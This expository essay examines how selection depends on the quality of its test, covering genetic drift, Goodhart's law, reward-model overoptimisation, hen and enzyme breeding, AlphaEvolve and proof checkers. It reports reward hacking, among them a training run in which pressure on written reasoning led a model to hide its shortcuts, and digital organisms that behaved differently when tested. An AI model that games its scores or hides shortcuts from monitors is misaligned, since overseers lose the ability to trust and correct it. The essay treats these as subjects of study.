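Chance can affect an individual's number of offspring far more than a beneficial gene variant does. Suppose the members of a species have two offspring each on average, and a variant raises the average to 2.02. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is about 1.4, or seventy times the variant's effect. Comparing 10,000 carriers with 10,000 non-carriers would not reliably reveal the benefit in one generation, because chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.02 between the averages of groups that size.

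A variant gets a repeated test because many organisms carry it over many generations, and a larger population repeats the test more often. Kimura's formula for a single new mutation with advantage s, in a population of N organisms with one copy of each gene, shows how much this matters:

probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Selection has almost no effect on fitness differences much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size, however many generations pass. In a population of 1,000, a mutation with a fitness advantage of 0.01 per cent has a 0.110 per cent chance of reaching fixation, compared with 0.100 per cent for a neutral mutation and 0.090 per cent for an equally harmful one. In a population of a million, the helpful mutation is 200 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, and the harmful one practically never does.

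Natural selection has a systematic error as well as the random noise of drift. In an asexual population, every descendant of a mutant inherits the rest of the mutant's genome along with the mutation. A useless mutation in an excellent genome therefore does well in every carrier, and having more carriers does not correct the error. The passenger mutations in Lenski's bacteria spread in this way. Recombination turns much of this systematic error into random error by placing the same variant in many different genomes.

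### Goodhart's law

Under the gain formula, errors in evaluation waste some selection but never reverse its effect. As long as the measure correlates positively with the target, however weakly, more selection still improves the target. Experience with exams, sales quotas and AI training suggests a worse problem, that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law).

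David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure, and Gao and colleagues apply them to language models. Regressional Goodhart is caused by noise, as in the worked example, where the winner does worse than its score suggested but still better than average. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the target among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the examples a scorer learned from, but selection for length can go far past the point where length helps.

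Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the target have a common cause. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not add information. In adversarial Goodhart, the candidate manipulates the test. Gao and colleagues thought 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might stop applying once models could.

A score can also be badly wrong and do no damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overstates every candidate by the same constant. It still ranks the candidates perfectly, so selection loses nothing. The damage depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the candidates that selection favours.

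### A test that is almost always right

A single correlation can hide errors concentrated among the highest scores. A test might report the target exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault and scores 5 standard deviations above the mean whatever its quality. The score would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the target, so the gain formula would predict almost no waste.

| Number of candidates | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with the faulty test |
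|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.30 | about 5.0 |

Among 100 candidates there are usually no faulty scores, and the test works well. Among 10,000 there are about ten, and the candidates with those scores take the top places. The winner is then no better than a random draw, even though the test has a correlation of 0.99 and picking one candidate from 10,000 amounts to thirteen bits of selection.

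The gain returns at ten million candidates because a few correctly scored ones now exceed 5, the highest score the fault can give. Wahi notes that a target can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover. In this example, it rises, falls and then recovers as the number of candidates grows.

If errors had no upper limit, the recovery might never happen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a score that is the sum of the target and an independent error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth and earthquake damage have very heavy tails, whereas a bell curve has light ones.

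Suppose a selector accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising that threshold. A candidate can score very high because it is very good or because the error in its score is very large. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the target value, an ever larger majority of the accepted candidates owe their scores to large errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average target value of the accepted candidates then falls back to the average of the whole population. They also prove that accepted candidates' average target value rises without limit as the threshold rises if the error's tails fall away fast enough and the target value has no upper limit.

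The result implies that limiting the amount of selection does not always keep it safe. Developers who train a language model on a learned score usually penalise its relative entropy from the original model, which measures in bits how far its answers have moved. If the scores are heavy-tailed, a model could still give ordinary answers nearly always and, on rare occasions, an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, and its relative entropy arbitrarily close to zero, with no improvement in the target.

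Kwa and colleagues tested how likely this is in practice, using two fairly small scoring networks. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores for the written texts looked roughly normal, with light tails. For random tokens, it was unclear in one of the two networks whether the tails were light. They then searched directly for sequences with exceptional scores. A model that used the best one in 1 per cent of its answers would move about 19 bits from the original and raise its average score by only about 0.02, far less than ordinary selection would gain for the same number of bits.

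So catastrophic Goodhart did not threaten those two scorers. But the theory's reassuring half assumes that errors are independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are. A score with a fixed maximum removes the mathematical catastrophe but, as the faulty test shows, does not protect a selector who has 10,000 candidates instead of ten million.

### Measurements with reward models

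A reward model is a network that learns to predict how much people will like a new answer from pairs of earlier answers and a record of which one people preferred. Developers have trained language models on these predicted scores since before the first chatbots became popular. This practice let researchers measure what happens to a target as selection on its proxy grows stronger.

Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion adjustable values in place of human judges. They called its scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion values, on most of these labels. They then selected for high scores from the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

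They selected in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The gold reward followed these curves, where d is the square root of the relative entropy from the original model:

best of n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β·ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the loss term cancels half of the gain from the first term. At four times the relative entropy of the peak, it cancels all of the gain.

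Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000. The formula still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a relative entropy of about 14 bits. This makes it more trustworthy than a formula fitted after seeing all the results.

The first term of the curve restates the gain formula. For normally distributed scores, the selection intensity of best-of-n sampling is close to the square root of twice the relative entropy in natural units, so a test with a fixed correlation with true quality gives a gain proportional to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

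Reinforcement learning needed a far larger relative entropy from the starting model than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, because a model can change in many ways that do not affect the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using relative entropy to compare amounts of optimisation between methods. Penalising relative entropy did not improve the gold reward reached at a given value of it, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same relative entropy.

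They also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times along the way would raise the final gold reward by β·d·ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round. New labels correct an outdated proxy but do not affect the ordinary noise in α.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used the language model GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Dropping the explicit score therefore does not avoid overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length did not remove it either, and may have made it worse.

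### How much selection a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat answers as independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and let M be the number of comparisons, K the relative entropy in natural units and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Then

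gain in target ≤ σ·√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The first limit applies however good the labels are. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can do better than choose the best answer in the data. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons support about 19 bits of selection, and the limit stops rising beyond that. More data raises the limit very slowly, with an increase of only 37 per cent from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

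Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They plotted each proxy's peak gold reward against the number of comparisons, M. With noise-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. A curve in ln M fitted practically as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is less certain than the main result, that extra labels bring sharply diminishing returns.

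When the experiment was repeated with 33.6 per cent of the labels reversed at random, the same slow growth appeared, with a slightly looser fit. This would be expected of random noise, because a network that learns from many comparisons averages over their mistakes. Labels that always favoured long answers would instead have taught the network to favour them too.

The gold standard in these experiments was another network, which may share blind spots with the proxies and certainly differs from what people want. The curves therefore measure the gap between a small model and a large one, but not the gap between the large one and human judgment.

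Wahi reports a case from a working system in which selection acted on written instructions instead of a network. An automatic judge checked whether a model's explanations matched the approved reasoning. One change to the instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by making the model use vocabulary the judge scored highly. The gold reward, which was the model's precision in identifying defects, did not change, so a developer who waited for it to fall would have missed the problem.

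### Training on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a related problem. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is solving the task or taking a shortcut that only earns the score, which researchers call reward hacking. Training directly on this reasoning can favour reasoning that does not mention shortcuts over solutions that avoid them. Google estimated the effect of such training by analysing an existing run that had used it.

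*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

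Anyone judging the run by the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. In a comparable Google run, where the reasoning was hidden from the training score, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about the 26 per cent increase, since reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts without that pressure. The run was also small and did not contribute to any product.

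As long as training leaves the reasoning alone, it provides a second measurement, separate from the score, that can reveal a bad solution. Selecting on the reasoning wasted selection and also made the reasoning less informative, just when the solutions needed more checking.

By December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). A measured cheating rate depends on how well testers can detect cheating, so it is most convincing when they examine the solutions as well as the explanations.

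### Checking whether an evaluation is failing

The most direct check is a held-out measure, a second test of the target that plays no part in the selection. Wahi treats it as a sign of over-optimisation when the proxy rises from one step to the next while the independent measure falls. A proxy that rises while the independent measure stays flat, as with the judge's favourite vocabulary, is also a warning. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments not used in training, prompts designed to provoke failures, and checks on whether the scores are well calibrated.

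The second test must have different sources of error from the first. Repeating a test in the same wind tunnel would reveal random noise but not the effect of the tunnel's walls. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable when it is used for selection. If a team trains fifty models and releases the one with the best held-out result, it has selected on that result and needs another test to find out how good the model is.

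Inspecting the top scorers takes less effort, and selection concentrates the errors among them. With the faulty test and 10,000 candidates, almost all of the top ten would be faults, and an engineer examining them would find the problem within the hour. A random sample of 100 candidates would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a fault. When inspection reveals a suspicious habit in a trained model, the next step is to find what rewarded it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

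Some developers respond by selecting on several scores at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a model against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This makes it harder for the model to exploit an error peculiar to one proxy. It cannot help with an error that all the proxies share, which can exist even if they correlate highly with the true reward among ordinary candidates.

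The third check is to plot the gain in the held-out measure against selection intensity. A plot against the number of candidates would flatten even with a perfect test, because going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61. Against selection intensity, a test with a constant correlation gives a straight line whose slope is that correlation times the target's spread. If the line bends downwards, the correlation is getting worse among the top scorers, and if it starts to fall, further selection does harm.

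For the faulty test, extrapolating from the gains at 10 and 100 candidates would predict a gain of about 2.8 at 1,000, but the measured gain would be 1.19. Each point should be an average over many winners, since a single winner can easily be off by most of a standard deviation. The plot can also look straight when the evaluation is poor, because a score that is mostly noise gives a straight line with a shallow slope from the beginning. More selection then does no harm, but it takes far more resources than a better test would.

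## Comparing the tests used by nature, breeders and engineers

The results of selection depend heavily on the test, and five properties of a test matter most. Accuracy is how closely the score follows the chosen target, which is the correlation in the gain formula. Detail is how much the selector can learn from a result about which parts of a candidate work. Resource use is what one trial uses up, and delay is how long the selector waits for the result. Resistance to exploitation is how well the score still follows the target after selection has had many chances to find candidates that raise the score without getting closer to the target.

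A test that is good on one property is often bad on another. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel gave detailed results quickly and cheaply, but only a flight could show how a glider handled a gust, and flying put the glider and its pilot at some risk.

### One result per life

Natural selection tests whole organisms in the real world. If a longer wing saves a bird energy at sea but breaks more often on landing, both effects change how many young the bird raises, as does any effect on courtship or resistance to cold. No laboratory test covers so much. But natural selection tests only for reproduction, and each organism's whole life supplies a single result, its number of offspring. If that number averages two and varies by chance as a Poisson distribution does, it carries about 2.5 bits, nearly all of which are due to chance.

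Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, so no organism can cheat this test by its own standard. A cuckoo that leaves more offspring by laying its eggs in other birds' nests passes. For a person who wants birds that care for their young, however, the test fails, because the cuckoo passes without doing so. The table compares natural selection with four tests that people use.

| Test | Accuracy | Detail | Cost of a trial | Delay | Resistance to exploitation |
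|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covers everything that affects reproduction, but very noisy for one organism | One number | A whole life | A generation | Complete for reproduction, none for other targets |
| Counting one hen's eggs | Good for that hen, poor for her cage | One number | A hen's keep | About a year | Low if hens can gain by harming others |
| Measuring an enzyme in a small well | Depends on how closely the well resembles the intended use | A measured activity | Low | Days | Moderate |
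| Scoring a program automatically | Exact for some mathematical problems, poor for vague goals | Whatever the programmer records | Computer time | Seconds to hours | Low if the scorer has loopholes |
| Checking a formal proof by computer | Almost exact for the theorem as written | The step that fails | Computer time | Usually seconds to minutes | Very high |

### When an evolved solution deserves deference

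Because nature's test is so broad, people who want to improve a healthy human body with drugs, surgery or genes have a reason to be careful. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature*. If a proposed change would be an improvement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Anyone without a good answer should suspect a hidden drawback. They recognise three kinds of good answer, which they call changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

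The body's trade-offs change when the conditions it evolved for no longer hold. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns the share is 60 per cent. When food was scarce, a brain that burned more calories could have been a net disadvantage even if it worked better. For someone with plenty of food, the extra calories hardly matter. Bostrom and Sandberg compare such improvements to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, which takes far less skill than designing the car. They are more cautious about drugs that keep people awake, because sleep saves energy but also has other functions that scientists do not fully understand and that plentiful food does not replace.

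Value discordance arises because people want things other than the greatest number of descendants. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the earlier chapter, gives contraceptives as an example. Humans did not evolve a voluntary switch for fertility because people who used one would often have left fewer children. This argument is harder to make for a pill that improves memory. A good memory probably helped people to survive and reproduce, so if a small change could improve it, that change probably has a drawback. Some mice with genetically enhanced memory were also more sensitive to pain.

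Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what natural selection can reach. Animals have no way to grow a titanium skeleton, however useful it might be. Inheritance also imposes limits. One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But if both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit two and a quarter inherit none. Selection can only change how common the variant is, whereas a drug that imitated the effect of a single copy could protect everyone.

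Natural selection is also limited by time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a variant with a 0.1 per cent advantage, which takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. They describe the variant as recessive, but the figure fits one that helps in a single copy. A recessive variant helps only organisms with two copies, and there are almost none of these while the variant is rare, so it would take about 10 million generations to spread as far.

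Critics object that the challenge assumes natural selection produces optimal results. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating natural selection only makes the challenge too strict, so a proposal that passes is even more likely to be safe. That is a fair defence of the proposals that pass, but rejecting useful treatments also does harm. A greater weakness is that an inventive person can find an evolutionary story for almost any proposal. Using the challenge alongside clinical trials and knowledge of how the body works, as its inventors recommend, limits the damage.

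The same reasoning applies outside medicine. An evolved solution deserves deference if the designer wants what selection tested for, in similar conditions, and if selection could have reached any better design through small changes. It deserves more if the species has long been numerous, because genetic drift can outweigh small advantages in small populations. An engineer who wants a flapping drone that can land on a branch in gusty weather should be slow to dismiss a feature of a bird's wing that looks useless. The designer of an airliner has much less reason to defer to the bird, because an airliner does not need to flap or fold its wings and can use aluminium and kerosene, which birds cannot.

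### Selecting cages instead of hens

Breeders can change the test while leaving variation and inheritance as they are. Hens in a crowded cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and selecting hens by their own egg counts can make the pecking worse. Suppose a hen lays 20 more eggs a year than average, but her pecking makes each of her eight cagemates lay five fewer. She ranks near the top, although her cage produces 20 fewer eggs because of her.

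An experiment that began in 1982 tested whole cages of hens instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how hens with the same father shared a cage and were selected or rejected as a family. The results changed greatly within a few generations.

| Measure, over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
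| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The figures are consistent. Laying 0.68 eggs a day for 348 days gives 237 eggs, and laying 0.52 a day for 169 days gives 88, close to the recorded 91. Egg output per hen housed rose 2.6-fold. Survival time doubled while the rate of laying rose by about 30 per cent, so most of the gain came from hens living longer.

It is less certain how much of the change was genetic. In generation 6, 9.1 per cent of Muir's unselected control hens died, and these hens lived one to a cage. The selected hens lived in groups and died at about the same rate, which is strong evidence that they had become easier to house together. But the fall from 68 per cent is measured against earlier generations of the selected line, and conditions may have differed between years. Most of the improvement in survival had appeared by the third generation.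 Muir found this speed the most surprising result, and it makes it harder to rule out that different conditions caused some of the improvement.

The cage test is more accurate for a farmer who sells the output of whole cages, and a hen cannot raise her cage's score by harming her cagemates. It is also less detailed and needs more hens for each result. With nine hens to a cage, 900 hens supply only 100 results. Housing relatives together makes up for some of this loss. A gene that makes hens peaceable is likely to be present in several sisters, so families differ more in their cage totals than random groups would.

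### Enzymes and the choice of screen

Directed evolution is breeding applied to molecules. Chemists make random changes to the gene for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Microbes produce the variant enzymes, and the chemists test them and repeat the process with the best. In her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution*, Arnold (2018) gives the field's basic rule as "You get what you screen for."

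Arnold's group measured the activity of each enzyme variant separately, which limited them to a few thousand. She could have searched millions in one experiment by using survival as the test, with microbes that grew only if their enzyme worked well. She rejected this because she wanted enzymes that work in unnatural conditions or make a specific product, which growth does not measure.

One of the first enzymes Arnold's group evolved was subtilisin E, which cuts up proteins and loses most of its activity in the solvent dimethylformamide. Keqin Chen repeatedly mutated it and measured its activity in increasing concentrations of the solvent. The resulting enzyme worked as well in 60 per cent solvent as the original did in none, a 256-fold improvement. That is eight doublings, and Arnold notes that a good mutation might provide only one, so the screen had to detect small differences reliably.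 The successful mutations lay on loops around the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens. Arnold's group could not explain why these mutations helped, but an accurate test allowed them to improve the enzyme anyway.

Chemists still have to choose between testing more variants and learning more about each one. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak, 2026) reports that searches for proteins that stick to a chosen molecule can cover 10^9 to 10^13 variants, but usually show only whether each variant sticks. Enzyme screens typically cover 10^4 to 10^8 variants and measure how active each one is. Results can come very quickly if chemists link an enzyme's activity to the reproduction of a virus. One such project completed about 200 rounds of evolution in eight days.

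Fast screens often use a substitute for the real reaction. For instance, chemists may attach a group to the starting material that glows once the enzyme has acted, but this can select an enzyme that prefers the altered material to the natural one. In screens that use tiny droplets, the glowing product can also leak into a neighbouring droplet and make a useless variant look good. Tomkova and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the best variants on the real material as a held-out measure.

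A screen on one material also cannot show what an enzyme does to others. *Promiscuity‐Guided Enzyme Evolution via Substrate Multiplexed Screening* (Weilbaker, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reviews screens that mix several materials and measure every product. In one project, researchers wanted an enzyme to act on certain new compounds but leave the amino acid threonine alone, because another enzyme in the same vessel needed it. A mixed screen let them check for both in one trial. But results from a mixture can mislead. One variant of another enzyme made more of a certain product than its parent did in the mixture, but was less efficient than its parent on that product's starting material alone. The mutation had mainly reduced competition from another material in the mixture.

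### Programs that met the score and missed the purpose

When programmers evolve software or simulated creatures, they write the test themselves, and selection can favour results that pass the test but aren't what the programmers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising cases from researchers, dating back to the 1990s.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move over land. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. An algorithm called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

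Other candidates interfered with the test or exploited errors in it. One evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the test gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Almost at once, the software got nearly perfect scores by applying a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. The force would have torn a real aircraft apart, so a real-world test is much harder to exploit in this way than a simulation.

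Organisms can evolve to behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He put each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction in the main population eventually sped up anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs resemble those of the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction along each line of descent and removing organisms that would have outpaced their ancestors.

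Programmers usually fixed such problems by changing the score or the simulator. The collection can't be used to estimate how common they were, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose from 90 submissions. It shows that exploitation requires no intelligence or intention, since random variation was enough, given many trials and a score that could be raised without doing the intended task.

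### Language models that propose candidates

Newer systems replace random variation with a language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, needs a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. The language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them become the basis for the next round. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit simplification, language-model training and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's first applications.

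Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases, and fell short on others. The programs it produced were usually search methods rather than direct descriptions of a solution, and each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best solution it could. One slow call to the language model could lead to millions of quick trials. Anyone who calculates bits per trial for such a system has to say whether a trial is a program or one of the solutions that the program tried.

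A cheaper language model can reach a goal for less money even if its proposals are worse. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost roughly a tenth as much overall, because the expensive model cost about 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

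A search with a reliable evaluator can also be useful when most of its runs fail. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, became known for a result on cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found that result. The 136 failed runs used computing time but did not cast doubt on the successes, because a program can check directly whether any three points are in a line.

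All such systems depend on the evaluator. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), they can be used only when solutions take the form of programs that a computer can run safely and score with a sufficiently reliable measure. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked best when the score rose smoothly as solutions improved, and sometimes had difficulty when it did not.

Preparing a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, because such problems often come with an obvious score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other users, experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They had to work out what they wanted by seeing what incomplete criteria produced, much as Sims did with his falling creatures.

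AlphaEvolve's successors mostly change the search and keep the automatic scorer. *LabBook* (2026) names ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which between them improve how the system chooses parents, keeps its programs varied and divides up computing resources. Some researchers have applied the approach to other problems whose solutions can be checked exactly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for grids of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible without forming a forbidden pattern. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code for computing on encrypted data, and keeps only programs that give correct results and rank near the top.

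The search can be very simple if the check is good enough. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten circle-packing records for $28. It keeps only the best program instead of a population and calls the language model once per round, while separate code verifies each packing.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) gives a language model more detailed feedback than one overall score. The model predicts why a change should help, then receives results for each test case. The system reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls, compared with 2 million programs for one of FunSearch's results. The two systems worked on different problems, so the ratio does not measure the value of detailed feedback. The method adds delay because each round depends on the one before, whereas an evolutionary search can test many candidates at once.

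### Proof checkers

Even an evaluator that scores solutions without error can only confirm that a packing of circles beats the record, not that no better packing exists. It can test a formula for a hundred sizes, but not for every size. Showing that a packing is the best possible or that a formula always holds requires a proof, which a computer can also check.

A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. A wrong proof can pass only if the checker contains an error, which is rare. This reliability matters most when few attempts are correct. Suppose a language model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts. A test that passes one wrong attempt in 1,000 would accept about 1,000 wrong proofs for every correct one. For nine out of ten accepted proofs to be correct, the test could pass only about one wrong attempt in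 nine million. Human referees could hardly be that reliable, or read that many attempts.

Georgiev and colleagues combined both kinds of test on the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve used graded feedback from an evaluator to find a construction that seemed to work in general. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that it did and derived a formula for its size. A third, AlphaProof, then formalised the proof so that Lean could verify it with certainty.

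The remaining weak point is the statement of the theorem. If someone leaves out a condition when translating it into formal language, the formal version may be true for a trivial reason, just as an empty list counts as sorted. A mathematician still has to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

A computer can check a proof or time a program, but it has no comparable test for whether a history book is fair or a theorem was worth proving. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* concludes that systems like AlphaEvolve can do science only in fields that have evaluators. For open-ended tasks, developers have to rely on human judgment, which is slow and expensive, or on a network trained to imitate it, whose errors selection can exploit.

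When trials become easier to run, the gap between the two kinds of task widens. With a perfect test, going from the best of 1,000 candidates to the best of a million raises the gain from 3.24 to 4.86 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain rises only from 1.62 to 2.43. The same increase in candidates therefore widens the checkable task's lead from 1.62 to 2.43 standard deviations. The lead grows further if the weaker test also has faults that let poor candidates score well.

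People can sometimes write a test for part of an open-ended task. A scheduler for a data centre should waste little computing power and be easy for engineers to maintain. Waste is easy to measure, but selecting only for low waste may produce a schedule that nobody can understand. Other results, such as a drug's effect over twenty years, can be checked only after a long delay. A quick substitute measure allows many more rounds of selection in that time, but the value of each round depends on how well the substitute predicts the later result.

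## Using evolution's record to forecast machine intelligence

Natural selection produced human minds without anyone designing them, and several writers have concluded that engineers can probably build machines that match them. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought that intelligent animals likewise showed that thinking machines were possible. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

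In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments from evolution. The argument from problem difficulty holds that if blind search produced intelligence, the task cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will probably find some method of their own. The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds more specifically that engineers could repeat the relevant selection on fast enough computers.

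Both arguments assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers are good at problems of this kind, which evolution's record cannot establish. Someone with enough faith in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that defeat natural selection, and would not need the argument. The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces the assumption about engineers with an estimate of computing power.

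### Repeating evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms, because testing an animal's intelligence in a simulation means running its brain while it develops and learns. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

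Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations in a very simple model and 1.2 million in a realistic electrical one. Still finer models take up to 10,000 times more, while models that treat groups of neurons together take up to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer must also work a billion times faster than life:

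operations per second = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per neuron per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. The least demanding model, at about 1 operation per neuron, gives 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, supercomputers would need about 120 years to reach 10^34.

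Engineers could leave out much of this work. Selection favoured intelligence only where it improved reproduction overall. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. It also repeatedly removed mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could score candidates on intelligence alone and make the tests gradually harder.

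Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom mention savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table applies these savings to both ends of the corrected range.

| Saving | Lower estimate (operations per second) | Upper estimate (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^34 | 10^44 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^29 | 10^39 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^24 | 10^34 |
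| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^9 | 10^19 |

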